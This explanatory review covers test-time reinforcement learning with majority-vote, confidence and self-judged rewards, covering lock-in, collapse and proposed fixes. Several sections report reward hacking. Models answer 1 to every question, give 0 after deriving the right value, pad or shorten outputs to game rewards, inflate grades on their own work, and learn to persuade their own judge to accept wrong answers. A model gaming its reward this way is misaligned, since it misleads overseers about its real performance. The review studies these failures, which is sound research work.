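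Without an answer key, a training system can't observe the correct answer disappearing. It can observe whether the vote is still changing, which the researchers measure with a flip rate:

flip rate = share of recent steps at which the majority answer changed

If six successive votes on a question return 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the answer changes at three of the five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. If the next five votes all return 15, the flip rate falls to 0. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had fallen. But the flip rate also falls when the votes settle on the right answer.

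The researchers built a remedy called TTRL-Guard on this signal. It changes TTRL in three ways:

- While the majority answer keeps changing, the question has less weight in the update.
- During the same period, any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes gets a small reward, which helps a correct minority survive.
- When a question that was once contested settles on one answer, the program skips most further updates on it.

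The last rule also applies to questions where the model has settled on the right answer, so the method gives up some useful sharpening to avoid strengthening errors. The table shows the average pass@1 across the four benchmarks, first with ordinary TTRL and then with TTRL-Guard.

| Model | Score | Questions that lost accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 → 29.2 | 60.2% → 28.0% |
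| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 → 45.5 | 15.8% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 → 59.7 | not reported |

TTRL-Guard mostly preserved correct answers instead of finding new ones. On MATH-500, the share of questions that the Llama model got wrong throughout training barely changed, from 36.4% to 35.2%. The best-known gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. That is a 54% relative improvement, equivalent to between two and three more correct answers out of 30. Only one question lost accuracy in that experiment, with or without TTRL-Guard, so preventing such losses can't explain most of the gain.

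Lin and colleagues found that the method works best when between 30% and 70% of a model's initial answers are correct. A weaker model produces too few correct answers for the method to protect, while a stronger one has few questions on which its answers disagree. The best settings vary between datasets and, as with TTRL itself, are hard to choose without the correct answers.

### How much damage the counts show

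Lin and colleagues report that under ordinary TTRL, 21.6% of questions were "degraded" and 0.7% were "learned" across the three models and two of the benchmarks, a ratio of 31 to 1. The definitions account for part of this imbalance. A question counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or higher and falls by more than 20 points, but it counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%. A question that improves from 20% to 100% counts as neither.

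The figures for the Llama model are also hard to reconcile with its overall score. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions were degraded, with an average loss of 63 points, and another 36.4% were almost always wrong throughout. A model in that state could answer at most about a third of the questions correctly, yet its reported pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues argue that the damage doesn't show in the average, but gains on the remaining questions couldn't offset losses this large. The score may come from an earlier point in training than the question counts. The decline of correct answers during training is better supported than the exact number of questions it affected.

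The model initially answered the degraded questions correctly at least half the time, so the correct answer was usually the most common one, and sharpening on each question alone should have strengthened it. Bad luck in early votes can overturn a narrow lead but is less likely to overturn a wide one. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems worsens performance on easier ones. That would fit the experiments with shared weights, where the initially most common answer lost its lead more often when the model trained on the questions together.

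### When errors cancel and when they accumulate

This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that label errors largely cancel across a batch. But their training differed from Lin and colleagues' in two ways that affect how much errors cancel.

One factor is the number of questions used for each update. Wilson and colleagues used 256, well above the few dozen needed for the question-specific parts of the gradient to cancel out. Lin and colleagues sampled eight questions at a time and updated the weights in mini-batches of one, which leaves those parts little to cancel against.

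Hwang and colleagues found that a question's own vote has less influence in larger sets of questions. The vote supplied 80% of the push on the gap between the two leading letters in sets of two questions, 58% in sets of four, 24% in sets of 16 and 8% in sets of 64. These shares aren't directly comparable with Wilson and colleagues' figure of less than 1%, which measures the change in a model's whole output.

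The other difference is how often the model sees each question. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on about 5,000 questions from a pool of 29,000, so the model would rarely have seen a question twice. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes over MATH-500 and 60 over AIME. If the same wrong answer wins the vote on each pass, the errors it causes push the model in much the same direction and add up instead of cancelling. In Zuo and colleagues' 80 passes over AIME 2024, they could add up to as much as 80 times a single error. The real total would be smaller, because votes change and a question affects training less as the model's answers to it become unanimous, but by then the model has locked in its answer.

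| Experiment | Questions per update | Passes over each question | What happened to wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 256 | About 1 | Some on other questions became correct |
| Lin and colleagues, MATH-500 | 1, from batches of 8 | 30 | They rarely recovered |
| *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 32 questions with wrong votes | 32 | 600 | None was correct after step 100 |
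| Hwang and colleagues, correct answer second | 1 | Until decided | The correct answer won 12–19% of runs |

The experiments also used different models, questions and training settings, so the comparison isn't a controlled test. A better test would train the same model on the same questions and vary only the batch size and the number of passes.

Even with large batches and new questions, rollouts agreed with wrong majorities somewhat more often as training went on. In Wilson and colleagues' run with majority votes, the gap between the share of rollouts that earned a reward and the share that were correct grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. In the run with true answers, this gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Errors from different steps also shared a small common direction. The average cosine between them was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for updates based on true answers.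 These measurements cover only nine steps, so they don't show how far the errors would accumulate in a long run.

Lock-in concerns the answer to a particular question, so it can occur in the same run as cancellation, which concerns the direction of the combined update. In the experiment on 32 questions with wrong majority answers, the model locked in its errors on those questions, but its scores on other problems rose. The researchers suggest that small training sets cause mainly local changes. In a similar run on 32 ordinary questions, the model's outputs had changed little after 600 steps (a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original model). Longer training on larger sets, however, can lead to collapse across all questions.

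New questions help only if the model makes different errors on them. A misconception that affects many questions produces coherent errors, which a larger batch can't remove. Wilson and colleagues expect true answers to have their greatest advantage over votes in such cases, though they took measurements only in mathematics.

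## Where does reward hacking enter?

In reward hacking, the policy learns a general way to collect reward that has little to do with the content of the question. It can then be wrong on almost every question while the reward stays close to its maximum. Lock-in is narrower, because training entrenches a mistake about a particular question. A model with locked-in errors still gives different answers to different questions, and many of them may be right.

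### One answer for every question

A majority vote compares a model's answers only with one another. If every rollout answers 1, they all match the majority and earn the full reward on any question. Suppose a model works through each question and 60% of its rollouts match the majority, for an average reward of 0.6. Always answering 1 would raise the reward to 1.0, but the model would then be right only on questions whose answer is 1.

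Training can reinforce only answers that the model already samples, so a shortcut such as a constant answer must first appear among its rollouts. This probably happens on hard questions, where the rollouts scatter. If two of eight rollouts guess 1 and the other six all differ from each other, 1 wins the vote. If common guesses such as 0 and 1 win on many hard questions, the resulting updates push the shared weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated errors cancel across a large batch, but errors of this kind would add up. Once all the rollouts agree, the reward does nothing to move the model away from the constant answer.

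In the paper that introduced CoVo, Zhang and colleagues warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem, and experiments have produced almost exactly that result.

### Self-Rewarded Training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* introduced a majority-vote method called Self-Rewarded Training, which samples 32 solutions to each of 16 questions at every step and trains on all of them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on separate problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC.

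On 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 AIME problems from earlier years, accuracy rose about as much as it did with true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Accuracy rose just as quickly there at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. At its peak, accuracy was roughly double the model's original level and about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved.

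At 16 questions per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, before the model had seen the whole set once. Repeated training on the same questions, which drives lock-in, therefore can't explain the fall.

As accuracy fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose suddenly. The training objective penalised this divergence with a coefficient of only 0.001, so raising the reward from 0.6 to 1.0 would improve the objective unless the divergence exceeded 400.

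After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it output only the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The correct answer is 8. The random words did not lower its reward, because the program that counts the votes reads only the number in the box.

A larger and newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, so the failure isn't peculiar to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

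### Three ways to avoid the constant answer

The same researchers tried three remedies. The first was to stop training early. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough to find it. But this remedy requires some correct answers, and it gives up whatever longer training might have added.

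The second remedy was to take the labels from a frozen model. Before training, the program took a vote among the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to each question and stored the result as a fixed label. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to Self-Rewarded Training's. This suggests that updating the labels during training helps less than Zuo and colleagues supposed when they credited TTRL's improvement partly to labels that get better as the model does. Freezing the labels removes the incentive to give a constant answer, but it does not prevent lock-in, because wrong labels are never corrected.

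The third approach was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose these questions in two ways, by how often the original model answered correctly and by how large a share of its samples agreed, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. With either selection, the model made three passes without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on the full set with true answers. The three passes take about 1,090 steps, well past the point where accuracy had peaked on the full set.

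Easier questions may only postpone collapse, however. The reward on them quickly approached its maximum and settled around 0.9, which left little for training to change. The researchers acknowledge that collapse could still happen with more training.

### Correct reasoning, then zero

A model can also hack the vote while still working out the right answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards and examined its outputs at step 846. One question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. The model multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer.

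Another problem was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed. The model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both outputs received the full reward of 1.0 because every rollout had given the answer 0.

Zero is an unlikely mistake on either question, and the model had just written down the right value. It had learned a habit for the final line, the only part of the output used in the vote. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the model was doing well.

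The results varied by model. In the same experiments, Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable on mathematics with majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward rose. The researchers attribute these differences to how much relevant material each model saw in pretraining.

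Some researchers use the term reward hacking more broadly. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes "consistency reward hacking" in Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The share of rollouts giving the majority answer rose much faster when the model trained on votes than when it trained on true answers, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. In the paper's main results, the model scored 22.1% after training on votes and 62.7% after training on true answers for the same questions. The gap is much larger than the one Zuo and colleagues found on MATH-500, but the behaviour looks more like lock-in than a constant answer, since accuracy stopped rising but did not collapse.

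The same paper disputes Zuo and colleagues' account of lucky hits and argues that the model's tendency to converge on consistent answers is a major cause of limited training. Both accounts can be true because lucky hits become rarer as the model converges.

### Short outputs and repeated text

Confidence rewards have their own shortcuts because they score the whole output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared five self-generated rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with settings tuned separately for each reward.

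Rewarding the model for the probability of its whole output made its answers too short, because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.97, a five-token output gets over three million times the reward of a 500-token solution, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

Entropy rewards led to the opposite problem. They average entropy over the tokens, so a model can improve its score by adding text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has just repeated several times. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 400 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.11, although the solution is no better.

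The researchers suggest that using the average log-probability instead of the product would probably reduce the bias towards short outputs. But one of their two entropy rewards was that average, and it was one of the two rewards that produced repetition, so a reward corrected for length can still be hacked through repetition.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly in this comparison, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data. Padding or shortening the text doesn't directly affect a vote. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty collapsed in every setting. The mathematics model that stayed stable with majority voting collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. They used the same standard settings throughout and repeated a set of 1,024 questions, which may explain why self-certainty did worse there.

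### A judge with the same weights

When a model grades its own work, it can raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Africa and Ting tested the most direct version of this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). A model wrote an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1, and each update trained the model on both the answer and the grade. They define wireheading as manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task, and they treat it as a form of reward hacking.

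A model that grades its own answers has an incentive to inflate the grades, because accurate grades limit its reward to the quality of its answers, while it can always give a grade of 1. If accurate grades would average 0.2, grading every answer 1 raises the average reward by 0.8 without improving any answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the first, the model graded itself and that grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but its reward was the true score. In the third, the model gave no grade and its reward was the true score.

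When the Llama model set its own grade on summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. With the true score as the reward, its true score reached about 0.20. The true score is only a rough guide to quality because it measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.05 is too large for that to explain.

The condition in which the model's grades were ignored is the most informative, because it separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the grades averaged about 0.55 above the true score when they were ignored and about 0.92 above it when they set the reward, so more than half of the inflation was present without any incentive. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the model inflated its grades by only about 0.20 when they set the reward and hardly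 at all when they were ignored.

Inflated grades don't always stop a model from learning. Mistral-7B still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while grading itself too highly. Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two fairly small models, and that writing a high number is an unusually simple way to manipulate a reward.

A system can prevent that kind of reward hacking by training only on the answer and not on the grade. The model may then learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found this when Gemma-3-12B-it, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, served as both policy and judge on grade-school mathematics, with no reference answers shown to the judge. The researchers ran the training five times and tested each trained model on 256 separate questions.

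In three of the five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share that were correct did not change significantly. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterwards. The outputs also became longer, so the share that reached the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The other two runs showed no such inflation in acceptance, so chance can determine whether a model learns to get wrong answers accepted.

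The researchers then showed the same answers to a different judge, Qwen3-4B. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in two of the hacked runs, compared with 31% in a clean run. The model had learned to write wrong answers that were more persuasive in general, so using a separate model as the judge would have given only partial protection.

### How much does a model favour its own work?

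Many studies report that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Every model showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom.

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges favour predictable text, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable. Some self-preference remained among the most predictable outputs. The ratio was 1.48 on a programming benchmark but 1.03 on a medical one, where 1 means no bias.

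The size of this self-preference is disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers with an added control. Judges are often uncertain about questions they have answered wrongly themselves, and this uncertainty may lead them to choose their own wrong answer even if they don't prefer it. The control therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose that. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant.

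Self-preference in this sense may also matter less for training than for comparing models. In self-judged training, all the rollouts in a group come from the same model. If the judge adds half a point to each because it is its own, the group average also rises by half a point, and the advantages don't change. A bias distorts training when it favours some of the model's outputs over others. Length could produce such a bias, because self-preference grew with output length on both benchmarks in the rubric experiments. This would fit the longer outputs in the runs where Gemma learned to deceive its own judge, although no experiment has linked the two.

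Self-judging has also worked well in some cases. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended questions with several different judges. Using the model as its own judge worked nearly as well as using much larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B graded its own answers to health questions against detailed written criteria. Its answers improved, and its grading didn't get worse even though the researchers never trained it to grade.

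The written criteria may explain much of this success. They give the judge information from outside the model about what a good answer must contain, so a persuasive answer that leaves out a required point should lose credit. The Gemma judge had no such criteria or reference answers, and in Africa and Ting's experiment nothing tied the grade to the answer. In the Countdown puzzles, where a model could check its own arithmetic, the accuracy of its verdicts fell at first and then recovered.

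### When does collapse begin?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested whether the number of training questions matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions from DAPO. Each run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

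Training remained stable on the sets of 32 and 128 questions and collapsed on all the larger ones. When the researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with different random selections, training always collapsed on the sets of 512 and never on the sets of 32. The same model's stable run on 40 AMC questions fits this pattern, and that set is closer in size to those used in most test-time experiments.

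They also tried to prevent collapse on the full set by varying the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drift. These settings affected how soon the model failed, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes over the data.

The boundary between 128 and 512 questions isn't a general rule, however. The table compares these runs with the other majority-vote experiments.

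| Study | Model | Training questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 from DAPO | Stable for 600 steps |
| *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more from DAPO | Collapsed within 600 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 in science | Collapsed after about 500 steps, or 31 passes |
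| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 919 from AIME | Stable for 10 passes |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 5,800 easy ones from DAPO | Stable for 3 passes |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 from MATH | Collapsed after more than 2 passes |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 from DAPO | Peaked at 400–600 steps, in the first pass |

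Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained stable on 919 AIME questions and on 5,800 easy ones, so the difficulty of the questions and the model's existing knowledge also matter. In other runs, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared models by the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1%, which happens only when nearly all the rollouts agree on wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B reached that point by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Another 1.5B model, already trained on a different model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training on true answers.

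### Why small sets hold up

The two groups of researchers explain differently why training on small sets stays stable. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* attributes the stability to training running out of signal. When the model adapted to the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it soon settled on one answer to almost every question. The weights then stopped changing, before training could push the model toward a shortcut that worked on every question. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

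*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes instead that training on a small set of questions changes the model's behaviour only locally, whereas training on a large set changes it everywhere. It reports, as evidence, that the KL divergence was about twice as large after training on 512 questions as after training on 32. This is weak support, because both values are small and were measured on the training questions. Testing the explanation would require measuring how much the model had changed on other questions.

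Both explanations could be true, and either would mean that small and large question sets carry different risks. Repeating a small set locks in wrong answers, but training then largely stops. On a large, varied set, a shortcut that earns a reward on every question can spread over hundreds of training steps. Adding questions doesn't counteract it, because it earns a reward on those too.

Zuo and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025. Comparing TTRL with related methods, they wrote that majority voting "mitigates reward hacking", and they hoped it would allow unlimited lifelong learning on large datasets. They also acknowledged that TTRL inherits a risk of collapse from reinforcement learning in general. Several of them, including Zuo, later worked on *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which found that majority voting also collapsed, though more slowly than most confidence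 rewards. That study recommends self-generated rewards for small test sets and external checks, such as running code, for larger-scale training. It calls adaptation to small test sets safe only in the sense that overall accuracy didn't collapse. In its run on 32 questions with wrong majority answers, the model never corrected those answers.

None of these experiments used an unending stream of questions. The closest were the runs on large sets, where most questions were new to the model. In those runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to decline after fewer than 10,000 questions. If the pressure to agree lasts as long as new questions produce disagreement, a model that is never reset would stay under that pressure indefinitely. A stream with many easy questions might delay collapse, as the easiest third of DAPO did. Restoring the original weights after each question would stop a shortcut from building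 up across questions, but would also discard anything useful the model had learned.

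## Which repairs help, and what do they add?

A majority vote can be wrong because the program sampled too few answers, or because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues call the first error finite-rollout variation and the second population-majority bias. Most proposed repairs deal with the first error, and only a few add anything that could correct the second.

For a question with two possible answers, let V be the probability that a vote returns something other than the model's most probable answer. Then:

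probability of a wrong vote = V if the most probable answer is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

Here m is the number of rollouts and ρ is the probability that a single rollout is correct. When m is 64 and ρ is 0.7, V is at most 0.6%. When ρ is 0.3, V is equally small, but the vote is wrong at least 99.4% of the time.

The second error generally can't be detected from the model's outputs. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% on each of two questions, with equal confidence, but A is right on the first question and B on the second. Any rule that uses only the outputs will treat both questions alike, so it must fail on one of them. More rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%. Confidence may correlate with correctness on average, but checking whether it does for a given model and task requires correct answers.

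### Giving weak votes less influence

Wang and colleagues therefore designed PC-Dr.DPO to address sampling error. It pairs rollouts that gave the winning answer with rollouts that didn't, then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the winner in each pair. When the vote is weak, it gives more weight to pairs in which the current model already favours the winner. Those pairs require smaller changes, so the update is more cautious.

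The effect can be mild. If the model favours the winner with probability 0.6 in one pair and 0.4 in another, the published settings give the first pair 60% of the weight when half the rollouts agree and 69% when only a quarter do. This increase in weight lowers the bound on the size of the update by about 4%.

The method also stores a question's rollouts the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, it trains on the stored rollouts instead. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy was 58.4% with this step and 56.3% without it. But if the stored answer is wrong, the method still uses it, even when the later vote is correct.

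In tests of five Qwen and Llama models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on six benchmarks, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of TTRL, RENT and Co-rewarding in 24 of 30 settings. Those 24 include 18 wins, four ties and two AIME 2025 settings in which every method collapsed. On MATH-500, it scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than TTRL. It needs no more rollouts than TTRL, but it does need storage for the ones it saves.

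The collapses on AIME 2025 are examples of the other error. In a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the majority answer was wrong on almost every question, and accuracy fell to zero as agreement rose towards 100%. Cautious updates couldn't prevent this because the votes for wrong answers had become strong.

### When two of eight agree

Plain TTRL does nothing to discount a weak vote. If two of eight rollouts agree and the other six all differ, the pair wins. Each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the +1 that each winner gets when four of eight agree. In general, if f is the share of rollouts with the winning answer, each winner gets:

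A = √((1 − f) / f)

Giving rarer answers larger advantages makes sense with an answer key, because a rare correct rollout is worth learning from. With a vote, a small winning share f only means that the model was unsure. In a two-of-eight vote, the two winners' advantages add up to 3.46, the same total as in a six-of-eight vote, where each winner gets 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards a near-guess as hard as it does towards a strong majority's answer.

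Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave each winning rollout +1 and every other rollout −1. Two winning rollouts then receive a total of 2, while a six-of-eight majority receives 6. This change alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8 to 20.6 on AIME 2024 and from 73.0 to 75.0 on MATH-500.

Their full method, DDRL, also leaves out ambiguous rollouts. When they sampled 64 answers per question, frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either. DDRL therefore gives at most half of the training places to rollouts with the most common answer and the rest to those with the rarest answers. With four places and eight rollouts that split into four As, three Bs and one C, it keeps two As, the C and one B. B, which might be correct, then gets one penalty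 instead of three.

In a final stage, DDRL samples 128 new answers to each question and fine-tunes the model on those that match the majority. The table shows the average score over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 at each stage.

| Model | TTRL | Fixed advantages, fewer ambiguous rollouts | With final fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
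| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.3 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

Most of the first model's gain came from fine-tuning, which takes only three to five minutes per benchmark. But Huang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on majority answers in 2022, and this method doesn't protect against a wrong majority. For the Llama model, nearly all the gain came from the first two changes, so handling weak votes better can help on its own.

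### Refusing to pick a winner

A stricter option is to give no reward when the vote is unclear. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It would reject the two-of-eight pair for lack of support, and A in the 4–3–1 split because the lead is exactly 12.5 points.

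SCRL also penalises an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was more uncertain than average while writing it. In a run on AMC, the penalised answers were almost always wrong, because it is easier to identify a wrong answer than the right one. The penalties also mattered more than the strict thresholds. Without the penalties, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2 on AIME 2025 instead of 8.4.

A third part of the reward slightly favours answers written with lower entropy. When no answer qualifies for a reward or a penalty, only this part remains, so SCRL falls back on confidence instead of fully abstaining. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales this small preference up to a full-sized advantage. In the 4–3–1 split, suppose the B rollouts had lower entropy than the rest, which were all equally uncertain. By the published formulas, each B rollout would get an advantage of +1.29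 and every other rollout −0.77. An answer key would give the same advantages if B were correct, but SCRL would give them even if B were wrong.

The table shows scores on AIME 2025, first with TTRL and then with SCRL.

| Model | 32 rollouts per vote | 64 rollouts per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.6 → 8.4 | 3.9 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.8 → 26.9 | 19.0 → 22.8 |

SCRL's advantage over TTRL shrank when the number of rollouts used for voting doubled, as expected if SCRL mainly repairs sampling error. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly 8 points on average across five benchmarks, but most of that came from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems on which TTRL's training broke down. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was about 3 points with 32 rollouts and 2 with 64.

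SCRL requires no additional rollouts, but it provides less training signal. Qwen2.5-3B did worse on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL (29.5 against 31.6). Its answers there were so scattered that SCRL seldom rewarded any of them.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, do away with the single winner. Their method, DARE, rewards every answer by its share of the votes, adjusted for uncertainty:

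reward ∝ number of rollouts with the answer / their average entropy

Suppose the average entropy in the 4–3–1 split is 0.3 for A and C and 0.2 for B. The rewards are then 0.42 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.11 for C, and the advantages are +0.17, +0.63 and −2.59. Under TTRL, each B would have received an advantage of −1. DARE adds a bonus for less common answers written with low entropy and drops answers whose share is very small.

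DARE's average gain over TTRL on five benchmarks was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8 with TTRL, 16.6 when shares were rewarded without the bonus or the pruning, and 19.8 with the full method. DARE uses the same rollouts as TTRL, so it adds little compute. It assumes that more probable answers are more often correct, so if a model writes a wrong answer often and confidently, DARE gives that answer the largest reward.

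### Asking the question another way

Rewording a question may expose an answer that depended on the original wording. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Harmony, a 2025 method that rewords the question and selects an answer with consistent support across both versions. An answer that has the most support under one wording but almost none under the other loses its advantage.

In TTVS, Bai and colleagues turn each question into a cluster of variants and train on all of them. They first take a majority vote on the original question, then give the model the winning answer and prompt it to write new versions of the question that have the same answer. Some updates use a separate vote for each version, and others pool rollouts from the whole cluster into one vote.

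With TTVS, Qwen3-4B scored 90.3 on MATH-500 and 36.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 85.0 and 26.7 with TTRL. Across six Qwen models, the average gain over TTRL on four benchmarks ranged from about 2 to 8 points. But each variant is voted on separately and needs its own full set of rollouts, so the model also gets much more training on each question, which could account for part of the gain.

A wrong majority answer can carry over into the variants. Suppose the model's majority answer to the restaurant question is $96, which leaves out the appetizer. The model is then prompted to write a new question whose answer is 96, which it can do by leaving the appetizer out of the question. Rollouts on the new question would correctly answer 96, and a pooled vote would count them as support for 96 on the original.

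TTVS also skips a question when more than 87.5% of the rollouts agree. This saves computation on questions the model already answers reliably, but agreement doesn't distinguish them from questions on which most rollouts give the same wrong answer, so those get no variants either.

In Co-rewarding, two wordings of a question supply each other's labels. Other researchers got less favourable results with it than its own paper reported. Wang and colleagues compared it with TTRL in 30 settings, using the same number of training examples for both, and it scored lower in 23 and higher in two. Du and colleagues tested both methods on four models, and Co-rewarding had the lower average on all four.

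Rewording a question can help when an error comes from an ambiguous phrase or an unusual presentation. But if the model misremembers a formula, it will probably use the same wrong formula on every version, and the votes will agree on a wrong answer. A direct test would reword questions whose majority answer is wrong and count how many keep that answer.

### Running code to check the votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* introduces T3RL, which gives more votes to rollouts whose answers are confirmed by running code. A second model translates the reasoning in each rollout into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the rollout's answer, the rollout gets five votes instead of one. Suppose four rollouts answer A, three answer B and one gives another answer. If one B rollout passes the check and no A rollout does, B wins by 7 votes to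 4.

T3RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. The average gain per model ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8 with TTRL and 20.8 with T3RL. Its gain on MATH-500, from 73.0 to 74.6, was smaller than the variation between runs.

With 64 rollouts, T3RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL and took 26% longer. But with 16 rollouts, it scored 20.0 on AIME 2024, beating TTRL with 64 rollouts while using 60% fewer tokens.

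The interpreter is reliable, but the second model's translation into code isn't. That model was a small coding model that scores only 1.7 on AIME, and fewer than 40% of the rollouts it approved were correct. This is why T3RL gives approved rollouts extra votes but keeps the others. Discarding them made the results less consistent.

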